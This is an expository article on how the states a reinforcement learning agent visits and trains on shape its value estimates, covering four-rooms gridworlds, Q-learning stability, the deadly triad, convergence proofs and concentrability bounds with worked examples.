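# How the states a reinforcement learning agent visits shape its value function: evidence from gridworld experiments

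## Value functions, state visitation and the four-rooms gridworld

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that bring it reward. Many agents keep a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The data for that estimate come from the agent's own behaviour, so an agent that always takes the same route to a goal gathers plenty of evidence about the route and none about the rest of the map. Its estimates for the rest of the map can be badly wrong without reducing its reward, until something pushes it off the route. Researchers study this dependence in gridworlds, small simulated mazes of square cells, because they can calculate the correct value of every cell and compare it with what the agent learned. One popular, long-used gridworld has four rooms with a doorway between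 each pair of neighbours.

### States, actions and values

A corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, is enough to introduce the terms. Each attempt at the task, called an episode, starts with the agent in cell 3 and ends when it enters the goal, cell 5. The agent can move left or right in every cell, but moving left in cell 1 leaves it where it is. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives a reward of 0.

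The agent's cell is its state, because nothing else about the past affects what happens next. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses: π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, give the standard definition of the value of a state under a policy:

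Vπ(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | start in s, follow π ]

Here E is the average over all chance outcomes, and r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at successive steps. Qπ(s, a) is the same average for an agent that first takes action a and then follows π. V* and Q* are the values under the best possible policy.

With γ = 0.9, the optimal values in the corridor can be calculated by working back from the goal. One step right from cell 4 earns the reward, so V*(4) = 1. Each further step from the goal multiplies the value by 0.9, giving 0.9 for cell 3, 0.81 for cell 2 and 0.729 for cell 1. In cell 3, going right has Q* = 0.9 and going left has Q* = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, and the agent only needs to compare these two numbers to act well. The same cells are worth less to an agent that moves at random (only 0.47 for cell 3), so a state's value always depends on the policy.

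Working backwards is an instance of the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of its successors:

V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in each, and r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward. There is one such equation per state, and Sutton and colleagues note that the system has a unique solution. When p and r are known, value iteration can find it. The method starts with a value of zero for every state and repeatedly replaces each state's value with the right-hand side of its equation. In the corridor, the correct values spread out from the goal by one cell per sweep through the states, so all of them are correct after four sweeps. A learning agent does not know p and r and has only the steps it has taken to learn from.

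### The visitation distribution

Which steps those are depends on the policy. Let h(s) be the probability that an episode starts in state s, and η(s) the average number of steps per episode that the agent spends there. Time in a state comes either from starting in it or from moving into it, so

η(s) = h(s) + Σ η(s̄) Σ π(a | s̄) p(s | s̄, a)

where the first sum runs over the possible previous states s̄ and the second over the actions. Dividing by the total gives the visitation distribution, the share of the agent's time that each state takes:

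μ(s) = η(s) / Σ η(s′)

For a random policy in the corridor, the equation for cell 1 is η(1) = ½η(1) + ½η(2), so the agent spends equal time in cells 1 and 2. The equation for cell 2 then implies that it spends equal time in cells 2 and 3. The agent enters cell 4 only from cell 3, and does so on half of its visits there, so η(4) = ½η(3). Substituting these results into the equation for the starting cell, η(3) = 1 + ½η(2) + ½η(4), gives η(3) = 4. The shortest-path policy visits cells 3 and 4 once each.

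| Cell | Optimal value V* | Steps per episode, random policy | Share of time, random policy | Share of time, shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 4 | 29% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 4 | 29% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 4 | 29% | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 14% | 50% |

The random agent wastes most of its 14 steps but visits every state. The efficient agent takes two steps, and its coverage, the fraction of possible states that appear in its data, is one half. If we count state-action pairs instead, its coverage is two out of eight.

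Suppose the efficient agent has learned the correct values for cells 3 and 4 but still has its initial guess of zero for cells 1 and 2. Its value error, the gap between learned and optimal values, averages zero over the states it visits, 0.38 over all four cells weighted equally, and 0.44 over the cells weighted by the random policy's visits. A reported value error therefore means little unless we know how the states were weighted, and studies weight them differently. For example, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Off-policy Prediction Learning Algorithms in the Four Rooms Environment*, weight squared errors by how often the data-gathering policy visits each state.

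### Learning from the agent's own steps

Q-learning, the ancestor of many current methods, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every pair and adjusts it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The step size α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target, r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). That target contains another learned estimate, and training on such targets is called bootstrapping. With α = 0.5 and all estimates at zero, an agent that walks right from cell 3 raises only Q(4, right) in its first episode, to 0.5. In the second episode, the target for cell 3 includes that new estimate, so Q(3, right) rises to 0.225. Errors spread the same way. If the untried action "left" in cell 4 had a wrong estimate of 2, the maximum would select it, and the target for cell 3 would be 1.8, even though no state is worth more than 1.

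In a table with one entry per state-action pair, updating one entry leaves the others unchanged. Larger problems have too many states for a table, so the agent uses function approximation, which computes values from a smaller set of shared parameters. An update for one state then changes the values of others. If cells 2 and 3 had to share a single number and every update aimed at the correct optimal value, shortest-path data would set that number to 0.9, which is right for cell 3 but too high for cell 2. Random data, in which both cells appear equally often, would set it to 0.855, which is slightly wrong for each. The visitation distribution therefore determines how the error is divided between the two cells. In a neural network, the sharing is far harder to trace. In *Online Off-policy Prediction*, Ghiassian, Patterson and colleagues (2018) deliberately gave their agents a coarse description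 of the four-rooms maze, because the methods they compared barely differed when the description was nearly perfect.

The source of the agent's data also matters. On-policy learning uses only data from the current policy. Off-policy learning also accepts data from other policies, such as an earlier version of the agent or a random walker. The behaviour policy gathers the data, and the target policy is the one the agent learns about. According to Ghiassian and colleagues, the main requirement is that, in the states it visits, the behaviour policy must sometimes take every action that the target policy would take.

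Meeting this requirement does not make the data equally informative. Many off-policy methods correct for the mismatch by multiplying updates by the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities. Ghiassian and Sutton show that in four rooms, the product of these ratios can reach 2¹⁴, or 16,384, when a random walker happens to follow the target policy for eight steps. Corrections of that size make learning erratic unless the step size is very small. Combining bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data can even make value estimates diverge to infinity.

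Off-policy agents usually keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) from which they draw training batches. Because of the buffer, the training distribution, which is the share of learning updates each state receives, can differ from the visitation distribution. For example, an agent may still be training on cell 1 long after its last visit there.

### DQN, PPO and exploration

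DQN, or deep Q-network, is Q-learning with a neural network and a replay buffer. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, set out its training objective, which is to minimise the average of

[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q_target(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]²

over transitions from the buffer. Q_target is a lagging copy of the network, and it keeps the target from shifting with every update. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits DQN with making replay and target networks standard tools. Among its weaknesses the book lists a tendency to overestimate values because of the maximum, simple exploration, and no solution to transfer between tasks.

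Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the usual on-policy counterpart. It trains one network to output action probabilities and a second network, or a second output of the same network, to estimate V. The agent gathers a batch of experience with its current policy, then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than V predicted and lowers the probability of the others. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any probability far from its old value in a single round. PPO then discards the batch, so its training distribution stays close to the visitation distribution of the latest policy, whereas DQN trains on data from all the policies still represented in its buffer. A PPO agent that has settled on going right in the corridor gets no more data on cells 1 and 2, although their value estimates may still drift as the shared parameters change.

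Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best. The ε-greedy rule takes a uniformly random action with probability ε and the highest-valued one otherwise. Sutton and colleagues used ε = 0.1. In the corridor, this rule gives surprisingly little coverage. Once the agent knows the way, it spends under 3% of its steps in cells 1 and 2 combined, and only about three steps per thousand episodes in cell 1. The agent must draw the wrong action twice in a row to stray two cells from the route, and it reaches each further cell even less often. DQN agents therefore commonly start with a high ε and lower it. Weltevrede and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.01.

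Count-based bonuses steer the agent towards states it has rarely visited, so it relies less on chance to reach them. A common form adds β/√N(s) to the reward, where N(s) is the number of visits to state s so far and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 0.1, the bonus is 0.1 on the first visit to a cell and 0.01 on the hundredth. The Farama Foundation's *MiniGrid Documentation*, which covers a popular library of gridworlds, lists two ready-made add-ons of this type, Position Bonus and Action Bonus.

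Visit counts are useless when states hardly ever repeat, so methods such as random network distillation (RND) use a network's prediction error instead. An exploration bonus also distorts the value function, because the agent now estimates reward plus novelty. One remedy is to learn the bonus in a second value function. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for RND, then compares methods by the share of states they cover. Measuring value error in an agent that explores with a bonus requires separating reward from novelty in some way.

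### The four-rooms gridworld

Precup, Sutton and Singh (1997) introduced the four-rooms maze, a grid of rooms and hallways, in *Planning with Closed-Loop Macro Actions*, and their 1999 paper made it famous. They were studying planning rather than state visitation, and wanted to show that an agent plans faster with "options", multi-step actions such as walking to a hallway, than with single steps. In their example, six sweeps of value iteration with single steps gave non-zero values only to cells within six steps of the goal, while six sweeps with the room-to-room actions added produced an optimal policy for the whole maze. In both papers, the agent moved in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and otherwise slipped in one of the other three directions.

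Later researchers kept the floor plan and changed nearly everything else.

| Version | Open cells | Actions | What the agent perceives | Start and goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton and colleagues | 104 | Up, down, left, right, with slips | Its cell | Start in the upper-left corner, one of two goals |
| Ghiassian and Sutton | 104 | The same four, without slips | Coarse features of its coordinates | Endless walk, no resets |
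| MiniGrid default | 260 | Turn left, turn right, forward, and four with no use here | A 7 by 7 patch and its own heading | Both random |
| Weltevrede and colleagues | 40 | Turn left, turn right, forward | The whole grid | Drawn from a fixed list |

Most deep-learning studies start from the MiniGrid version, which is somewhat inconvenient for measuring values. According to the Farama Foundation's *Four Rooms* page, the reward for success is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed). The same cell therefore has a higher value early in an episode than late, but the agent's 7 by 7 view doesn't show how many steps have passed. Different places can also look identical in a view that small.

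Weltevrede and colleagues removed both problems. Their grid is 9 by 9 cells including walls, with rooms of 3 by 3 cells. The agent receives the full map, centred on its position, as four layers marking its position, the cell it faces, the walls and the goal. Reaching the goal gives a fixed reward of 1. With 40 open cells and four headings, one layout with one goal has 160 combinations of position and heading, few enough to show on one page.

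### Why doorways make visitation uneven

An agent that moves at random visits the doorways about as often as any other state. Ghiassian and Sutton ran a random policy for a hundred million steps and found that the agent spent nearly equal time in all 104 states, a little under 1% in each. Visits even out in the long run because a step from one cell to its neighbour is exactly as likely as the step back, and a blocked move leaves the agent in place.

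Visits become uneven once the agent has a goal to reach, because every route between two rooms passes through a doorway. In the 9 by 9 grid, a start and a goal picked at random inside the rooms fall in different rooms about three times in four. Most shortest paths therefore cross at least one of the four doorway cells, which together make up a tenth of the floor. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (2018) reports that in an 11 by 11 four-room grid, the four bottleneck states have the highest betweenness, a measure of how many shortest paths run through a point. An agent that has learned its task will therefore visit the doorways and the paths between them often, and some corners hardly at all.

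Short episodes skew the data in another way, by letting the starting room dominate. A random walker equally likely to be in any cell of a 25-cell room with two doorways has a 2/25 × 1/4 = 1/50 chance of stepping into a doorway on its next move. Leaving the room therefore typically takes dozens of steps, and a short episode may end first. The even spread that Ghiassian and Sutton measured needed a walk without resets.

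A small change in behaviour can also disturb the spread of visits across cells. In a second task, Ghiassian and Sutton changed the walker's behaviour in four of the 104 cells so that it chose one direction there 97% of the time. The walker then visited the cells next to those four more often and visited cells elsewhere less often.

### Contexts, training sets and test sets

Training and testing an agent in a maze with one layout, one goal and one starting cell can only show whether it has learned that maze, so researchers vary the task to test anything broader. A context is whatever stays fixed during an episode but may change in the next, which here means the wall layout, the goal position and the starting position. *A Survey of Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) formalises this by splitting the state into a context and an underlying state.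 The experimenter trains the agent on one set of contexts and tests the policy on another with no further learning, which is called zero-shot policy transfer. The generalisation gap is the average return (total reward per episode) on the training contexts minus the average return on the test contexts.

This split is routine elsewhere in machine learning, but reinforcement learning researchers adopted it late. Kirk and colleagues complained in 2021 that much of the field still tested agents in the same environment they had trained in. They also warned against benchmarks that generate every level from a random seed, because the experimenter then cannot tell how a test level differs from a training level. They recommended environments whose factors the experimenter can set by hand.

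The reduced four-rooms grid meets that standard. If each of the four doorways can be in any of three positions, there are 81 layouts, and combining these with all goals, starting cells and headings gives roughly half a million contexts. Weltevrede and colleagues trained on 40 of them and tested on 40 others. In one test set they changed only the agent's starting cell and heading, so the agent was still in states it could have reached during training. In another they also changed the layout, which put the agent in states it could not have reached.

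### Why researchers use such small worlds

Forty training contexts in the reduced grid contain at most about 6,200 non-goal states, or about 18,700 state-action pairs. An experimenter can list them all, solve the Bellman equation for each, and check the agent's estimates even in states it has never visited. In a video game with millions of possible screens, no one has the correct values for comparison. The calculation is even easier for a fixed policy in a maze without slips. Ghiassian and colleagues obtained exact values by running each policy once from every cell and recording the return.

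In small worlds, experimenters can also choose the training data directly. The Farama Foundation publishes two datasets of four-rooms experience, described on its *MiniGrid* dataset page. One comes from random actions and the other from an expert that heads straight for the goal. They correspond to the two columns of the corridor table, but on a larger floor plan. Training the same network on each dataset, with the maze and algorithm unchanged, would show the effect of the choice of data.

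Gridworlds also need much less computation, which is probably what decides most experimental designs. Ghiassian and Sutton estimated in 2021 that comparing ten algorithms on Atari games, with 100 settings each and 30 repeats, would take 30,000 times the computation of the original DQN run. In four rooms they tested about 20,000 combinations of algorithm and settings, with 50 runs of each. Weltevrede and colleagues needed about eight minutes per run on one desktop machine, so five exploration schedules with 100 random seeds each come to less than three days. This many repeats matter because two runs of the same deep-learning agent can differ as much as two algorithms do.

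Experiments in larger environments are needed to show whether effects found in a maze this small carry over to large systems, but the maze is still useful for checking claims exactly. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) tests whether an environment's rules can be recovered from an agent's Q-values alone. In a four-rooms maze without slips, Q-values learned for a single goal were enough to reconstruct the transition rules with zero error, and policies trained in the reconstruction were optimal for two goals the agent had never pursued.

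## Mathematical results on how training data shape a value function

When a value function shares parameters across states, the training distribution determines which states' values the agent estimates accurately, and it can also determine whether the estimates converge. Mathematical results on both effects are exact for simple approximators but much weaker for neural networks.

### Value learning as a repeated projection

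Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, write Q-learning with function approximation as two operations that alternate:

Qₖ₊₁ = Π_d T Qₖ

Qₖ is the full set of value estimates after k rounds. T is the Bellman backup, which replaces each estimate with its one-step target:

(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

An approximator with shared parameters usually cannot reproduce all these targets at once. Π_d, the projection, therefore picks the closest set of values that it can represent. For any set of targets f,

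Π_d f = the representable g with the smallest Σ d(s, a) [ g(s, a) − f(s, a) ]²

Here d(s, a) is the training distribution. DQN approximates this scheme because its target network keeps Qₖ fixed during fitting and a large replay buffer changes slowly.

In a table, the projection reproduces the target of every pair with a positive share, so the exact shares make no difference to the result. With shared parameters they do. Suppose states A and B have true values of 0.9 and 0.1, but the approximator must give both the same number w. If A receives a share p of the updates, the projection minimises

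p(w − 0.9)² + (1 − p)(w − 0.1)²

and the minimum is at w = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p).

| Split of visits, A to B | Estimate for both | Error at A | Error at B | Typical error, weighted by visits | Typical error, states weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 0.892 | 0.008 | 0.792 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| 50 to 50 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. Measured on its own data, the agent with the lopsided split looks five times as accurate as the other, although its estimate for B is almost nine times the true value. A hundred times more data with the same split would leave the estimate at 0.892. The error matters when the agent has to choose between states, because it will choose B over a third state worth 0.6.

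Bootstrapping then spreads the error to earlier states. If a state C leads only to B, with no reward on the way, C's true value is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, but its target in the next round is 0.9 × 0.892 = 0.80. C's estimate can therefore be wrong even if C has its own parameter and plenty of data.

### When the data decide whether learning is stable

In the example above, the estimates at least converge. They may not in the following example. Two states, X and Y, have estimates w and 2w. X always leads to Y, Y always ends the episode, and every reward is zero. Both true values are therefore zero, and w = 0 makes both estimates exactly right.

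The agent uses temporal-difference (TD) learning, the counterpart of Q-learning for a fixed policy. Its target is r + γV(s′), with no maximum over actions. Each update changes w by the step size, times the error, times the state's feature (1 for X and 2 for Y). With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, the two updates are

at X: w ← w + 0.1 × (0.9 × 2w − w) × 1 = 1.08w

at Y: w ← w + 0.1 × (0 − 2w) × 2 = 0.6w

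An agent that updates both states in turn multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6 = 0.648 per episode, so w falls from 1 to about 0.013 in ten episodes. An agent that updates only X multiplies w by 1.08 each time, so w grows from 1 to about 2,200 in 100 updates. Raising the estimate for X raises the estimate for Y by twice as much, so the gap between X's estimate and its target widens with each update.

To find the boundary between the two outcomes, let p be the share of updates that go to Y. When the steps are small, the average change in w per update is

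α[ 0.8(1 − p) − 4p ]w = α(0.8 − 4.8p)w

The estimate shrinks towards zero only if p is greater than 0.8/4.8, so Y must receive more than one update in six. A smaller step size slows the growth but does not change this threshold. For a discount factor γ, the threshold is (2γ − 1)/(2γ + 3), which rises towards one in five as γ approaches 1 and falls to zero at γ = 0.5.

On-policy data satisfy this condition easily, since every visit to X brings a visit to Y. Off-policy data can violate it. For example, the behaviour policy might usually take an action in Y that the target policy never takes, and the usual correction gives such steps a weight of zero. Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, treat a high value estimate as a promise of future reward. An on-policy agent that enters a highly valued state must later collect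 the reward or lower its estimate, but an off-policy agent can leave the target policy's path before either happens.

Their own version of the example shows that an even split of updates between the states does not always prevent divergence. The agent can move left to X or right to Y from either state, and the episode never ends. The behaviour policy picks left and right equally often, so it spends half its time in each state, while the target policy always goes right. Starting from w = 10, with the same discount and step size as before, a right move from X adds 1.6 to w and a right move from Y subtracts only 0.8. Both moves are equally common, so w grows without limit. Because Y now leads back to itself, its target is nearly as high as its estimate and the correction is weak. By the same calculation, Y would need more than two-thirds of the updates for w to shrink.

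Sutton, Mahmood and White propose emphatic TD, which reweights the updates. It weights each state by how often the target policy would visit it if it started from the behaviour policy's states, with later visits discounted. In the example, X gets a weight of 0.5 and Y gets 9.5, which is 95% of the total and enough to make learning stable. Sutton and colleagues prove that the average update is stable in this sense for any linear approximator, meaning one whose estimates are weighted sums of fixed features.

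### The deadly triad and Baird's counterexample

These failures come from combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which researchers call the deadly triad. Removing any one of the three stabilises the first X and Y example. With a separate table entry for each state, the estimate for X moves towards 0.9 times the estimate for Y and stops there. Without bootstrapping, the target for X is the actual return of zero, so an update at X multiplies w by 0.9 instead of 1.08. With on-policy data, each episode multiplies w by 0.648.

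Removing any one of the three elements has a drawback. Tables do not scale, learning from complete returns usually takes more data, and strictly on-policy learning rules out the replay buffer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that DQN has all three.

Divergence can happen even when the approximator is able to represent the right answer. *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gives the best-known example. A common version has seven states and eight weights, so the approximator can represent any set of values. Every reward is zero and γ is 0.99. The estimate for each of the six upper states is 2wᵢ + w₈, where wᵢ belongs to that state alone, and the estimate for the lower state is w₇ + 2w₈. One action leads to a random upper state and the other to the lower state. The behaviour policy mixes the two actions so that it visits all seven states equally often, while the target policy always chooses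 the lower state.

Suppose w₇ starts at 10 and the other weights at 1. The estimates are then 3 for each upper state and 12 for the lower state. All seven states have the same target, 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. The six upper states are each 8.88 too low, so together they push the shared weight w₈ up in proportion to 6 × 8.88 = 53.28. The lower state is 0.12 too high and pushes w₈ down in proportion to only 2 × 0.12 = 0.24. Raising w₈ raises the lower state's estimate twice as fast as the others, which raises the target again. The weights diverge for any positive step size, even if the experimenter computes the average update exactly instead of sampling it. Weighting the updates by the target policy's visits, which are nearly all to the lower state, restores convergence.

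The failure therefore comes from the mismatch between the data and the policy being evaluated, and more capacity of this kind does not fix it. Baird's example proves that divergence can happen, but not how often it does. Fu and colleagues saw divergence in only 0.9% of their experiments.

### The guarantee for on-policy linear learning

*An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) proves that TD learning converges when the data come from the policy being evaluated. The result requires that the agent follow one fixed policy indefinitely and keep returning to every state, that the approximator be linear with no redundant features, and that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Under these conditions, the weights converge with probability one to a single solution, whatever their starting values.

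The proof depends on measuring errors with the right weights. Let d(s) now be the share of time the policy spends in state s in the long run, and P(s′ | s) the probability that its next state is s′. Take two value functions that differ by f(s) in each state. After a Bellman backup the rewards cancel, and the difference in state s becomes γ times the average of f over the next states. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so

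Σ d(s) [ γ Σ P(s′ | s) f(s′) ]² ≤ γ² Σ d(s) Σ P(s′ | s) f(s′)² = γ² Σ d(s′) f(s′)²

The last step holds because if the agent's state is drawn from its long-run distribution, the next state has the same distribution. Each backup therefore multiplies the weighted distance between the two functions by at most γ. A projection with the same weights cannot increase this distance, so each round of backup and projection brings the estimates closer to the solution.

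If the data follow some other distribution, the last step fails, because the next states may fall where d is small. In the endless version of the X and Y example, Y gets half of the updates but is always the next state. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy show that for any fixed sampling distribution over two or more states, including the uniform distribution, they can construct a problem on which learning diverges. Since the long-run distribution is usually unknown in advance, they conclude that the practical way to sample from it is to follow the policy.

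Convergence alone does not make the estimates accurate. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, a shorter companion paper, give a bound for the solution that TD learning reaches. For the one-step method used here, it is

weighted error of the solution ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × weighted error of the best representable values

The factor is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. If the approximator can represent the true values exactly, TD learning finds them.

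The weights also make the bound looser for states with fewer visits. If the weighted error is e, the error in state s can be as large as e/√d(s). In the example with values of 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted error was 0.08 and state B had 1% of the visits, so the bound allows an error of 0.8 there, and the actual error was 0.792.

### Why Q-learning with a network falls outside the guarantee

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's proof requires a fixed state distribution d, but a Q-learning agent changes its policy as its estimates change, and so changes the data it learns from. They explicitly exclude this case, and point to examples in which a policy that is greedy with respect to the current estimates never settles.

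The maximum in the Q-learning target causes a separate difficulty. The backup still shrinks errors by a factor of γ, but only if we measure them by the largest error in any state. The projection minimises a weighted average of squared errors, which can increase the largest error. Fu and colleagues call this a norm mismatch. Suppose the approximator can represent only values of the form (w, 2w), with both states weighted equally, and the correct values are (0, 0). A backup with γ = 0.9 can reduce the largest error from 1 to 0.9 by producing the targets (0.9, 0.9). The closest values the approximator can represent are (0.54, 1.08), so the projection raises the largest error to 1.08.

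The endless X and Y problem behaves this way. Its targets are (1.8w, 1.8w), and the best fit to them is (1.08w, 2.16w), so w grows by 8% each round even when the agent finds the best fit every time. A target network alone does not prevent this.

A neural network is also not linear in its weights, which can be enough to break the guarantee for on-policy data. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy built an example with three states, a fixed policy and zero rewards, where the values the approximator can represent lie along an outward spiral. Each backup shrinks the estimates towards zero but also rotates them, so the nearest point on the spiral is further out than before. They said this approximator was contrived, and left open whether ordinary neural networks could fail in the same way.

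Q-learning can fail even with on-policy data. In *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation*, Fairbank and Alonso construct examples in which learning diverges under a greedy policy. The table of convergence results in *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning* includes counterexamples in which learning oscillates between the best and worst possible policies instead of diverging. On some problems, on-policy Q-learning also needs exponentially many rounds.

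Meyn (2024) proved that the weights of linear Q-learning stay bounded under a particular behaviour policy. The policy acts at random with probability ε and otherwise favours actions with higher estimates, which it divides by the size of the weights so that growing weights cannot make it ever greedier. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) build on this proof in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*. They show how fast the weights approach a bounded region, without a target network or a replay buffer. When the values are stored in a table, the same analysis shows that they converge to the correct values. With linear approximation, it shows only that the weights stay bounded, and the estimates may still be poor.

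*Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) conjectures that other behaviour policies would also work if they keep the rescaling and the random actions. The results for neural networks that Liu and colleagues survey rely on extra conditions, such as a fixed source of data, a behaviour policy that is already close to optimal, or changes to the algorithm. According to *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026), theorists still do not fully understand Q-learning with function approximation. The stable variant it describes is linear and uses a target network and a cap on the estimates.

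### Concentrability coefficients

Another line of theory assumes that the fitting goes reasonably well and asks how good the resulting policy will be. Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*, review a family of bounds with the common form

loss from following the learned policy ≤ C × F + E

F measures how badly the approximator fits the Bellman targets, and E covers the error from limited data and limited rounds. C is the concentrability coefficient, which measures how badly the training data under-represent states that the agent could reach. Munos introduced the simplest version in 2003:

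C₁ = the largest value of p(s′ | s, a) / d(s′) over all s, a and s′

The ratio is high when some action is likely to lead to a state that is rare in the data. If the data omit a state that some action can reach, C₁ is infinite and the bound gives no information. In the five-cell corridor, moves are deterministic, so C₁ is one divided by the smallest share of the data that any non-goal cell receives.

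| Training data in the corridor | Smallest share of any cell | C₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on cells 1 to 4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| Random policy | 1/7 (cell 4) | 7 |
| Shortest path | 0 (cells 1 and 2) | Infinite |

Random slips lower the coefficient, because no single next state is then certain.

C₁ treats every state as equally important. A later version, C₂, starts from a distribution ρ over the states that matter to the experimenter. Let c(m) be the largest ratio between the probability of being in some state after m steps, under any sequence of policies starting from ρ, and that state's share of the data. Then

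C₂ = (1 − γ)² Σ m γᵐ⁻¹ c(m)

where the sum runs over m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The factors in front of c(m) add up to 1, so C₂ is a weighted average. Very distant states count for little, but with γ = 0.9 the heaviest weights fall on the ninth and tenth steps, well away from the starting states.

Even if ρ covers only the best route, C₂ depends on every state that some policy could reach from that route. Shortest-path data in the corridor still give an infinite coefficient, since one step left from the start leads to cell 2. Santos and colleagues attribute this to bootstrapping, which can spread an error in a neighbouring state's value to states on the route. States that no policy can reach do not affect the coefficient, so the bounds do not limit the error in an agent's estimates there.

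### The case for spreading data evenly

An experimenter who knew the whole environment could look for the data that make the coefficient smallest. Without that knowledge, a cautious choice is to prepare for the worst case. Santos and colleagues frame the problem as a game. The experimenter picks the training distribution d, and an adversary who has seen it picks a distribution β of state-action pairs on which the estimates will matter. The adversary wants to maximise

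L = Σ β(s, a)² / d(s, a)

which is the squared ratio of β to d, averaged over the training data. Apart from a square root, it is the quantity inside a third version of the coefficient.

L is convex in β, so the adversary maximizes it by putting all the probability on the pair with the smallest share of the data. L then equals one divided by that share. With N pairs, the smallest share cannot exceed 1/N, and it reaches 1/N only if all shares are equal. The experimenter's best choice is therefore the uniform distribution, which has the maximum entropy (the greatest possible spread) and limits L to N. The corridor has eight state-action pairs, so the worst-case L is 8 with uniform data. It would be 100 if the smallest share were 1%.

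The argument is sound, but it assumes an unrealistically strong adversary. No policy in the corridor can spend all its time moving right from cell 3, because the move takes it out of that cell. If the experimenter knows which states will matter, there is less reason to treat all pairs alike. The uniform distribution may also be impossible to collect, since an agent has to pass through some states to reach others. Spreading the data evenly does not guarantee stability either, as Baird's example and the endless X and Y problem show. In both, the coefficients are finite, but F has no limit because the fitting error grows with the weights.

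### Why the bounds predict little in practice

Even the best coefficient is often too large to be useful. In the 104-cell four-rooms maze without slips, C₁ is at least 104 for any training data. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal and F is 0.01, the product C × F is at least 1.04. No policy can lose more than 1, so the bound gives no information about the actual loss, which might be zero. Santos and colleagues point out more generally that a bound can be true but too loose to reveal much about how an algorithm behaves. They add that the coefficients are hard to use for choosing data, because computing C₂ requires the transition rules and a search over all policies.

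Datasets can also differ greatly even when the coefficient is finite. Santos and colleagues built a four-state problem with two decisions to learn. In state s₁, action a₁ is correct and earns 100, with a 1% chance of continuing to s₂. In s₂, a₁ is wrong and earns −35, while a₂ earns 30. The approximator forces the value estimate for a₁ in s₂ to be 1.25 times the estimate for a₁ in s₁. The researchers then varied how the data were split between these two state-action pairs.

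| Share of the a₁ data that comes from s₁ | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Below about 48% | One |
| About 50% | Both |
| About 52% to 65% | One |
| Above about 65% | None |

As the share of data on a₁, the best action in s₁, grows, the agent eventually stops choosing it. The high reward in s₁ inflates the estimate for a₁ in s₂, so the agent picks the wrong action in s₂. Taking a₂ in s₁ leads to s₂, so bootstrapping passes the inflated value back to a₂ until its estimate exceeds that of a₁. At a 70% share, the fitted estimates in s₁ are about 49 for a₁ and 51 for a₂, against true values of about 100 and 20. This happens even though the data include every state and action, and the worst-case ratio for the tied pairs is less than twice its value at an even split.

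## Experiments in which the researcher fixes the training data

In the four-state problem of Santos and colleagues, moving a few percent of the data from one state to another changes which actions the agent picks. Such an effect cannot be isolated when an agent gathers its own data, because its value estimates shape its behaviour, its behaviour shapes the data, and the data shape the next estimates. An experimenter who finds a bad estimate cannot tell what first caused it. Many researchers therefore choose the training distribution themselves. If two agents have the same network and algorithm but different data, any consistent difference between them comes from the data.

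Some researchers assign a weight to every state-action pair. Others train the agent on a fixed dataset, or train several algorithms on one agent's recorded trajectory.

### Removing chance from Q-learning

Fu and colleagues began with a version of Q-learning that leaves nothing to chance, then put the usual difficulties back one at a time. They call this "unit testing", after the programmer's habit of checking each part of a program separately. They ran fitted Q-iteration, the alternation of backup and projection described earlier, in three versions:

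- The exact version knows the rules of the environment. It computes the correct target for every state-action pair and fits the network to all of them, using weights that the experimenters choose.
- The sampled version sees only a limited number of transitions, drawn according to those weights.
- The replay version also stores its transitions in a buffer and trains on draws from it, which makes it very similar to DQN.

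In the exact version, errors can come only from the network, the bootstrapping and the weights. If the sampled version does worse with the same weights, the extra error must come from the limited data.

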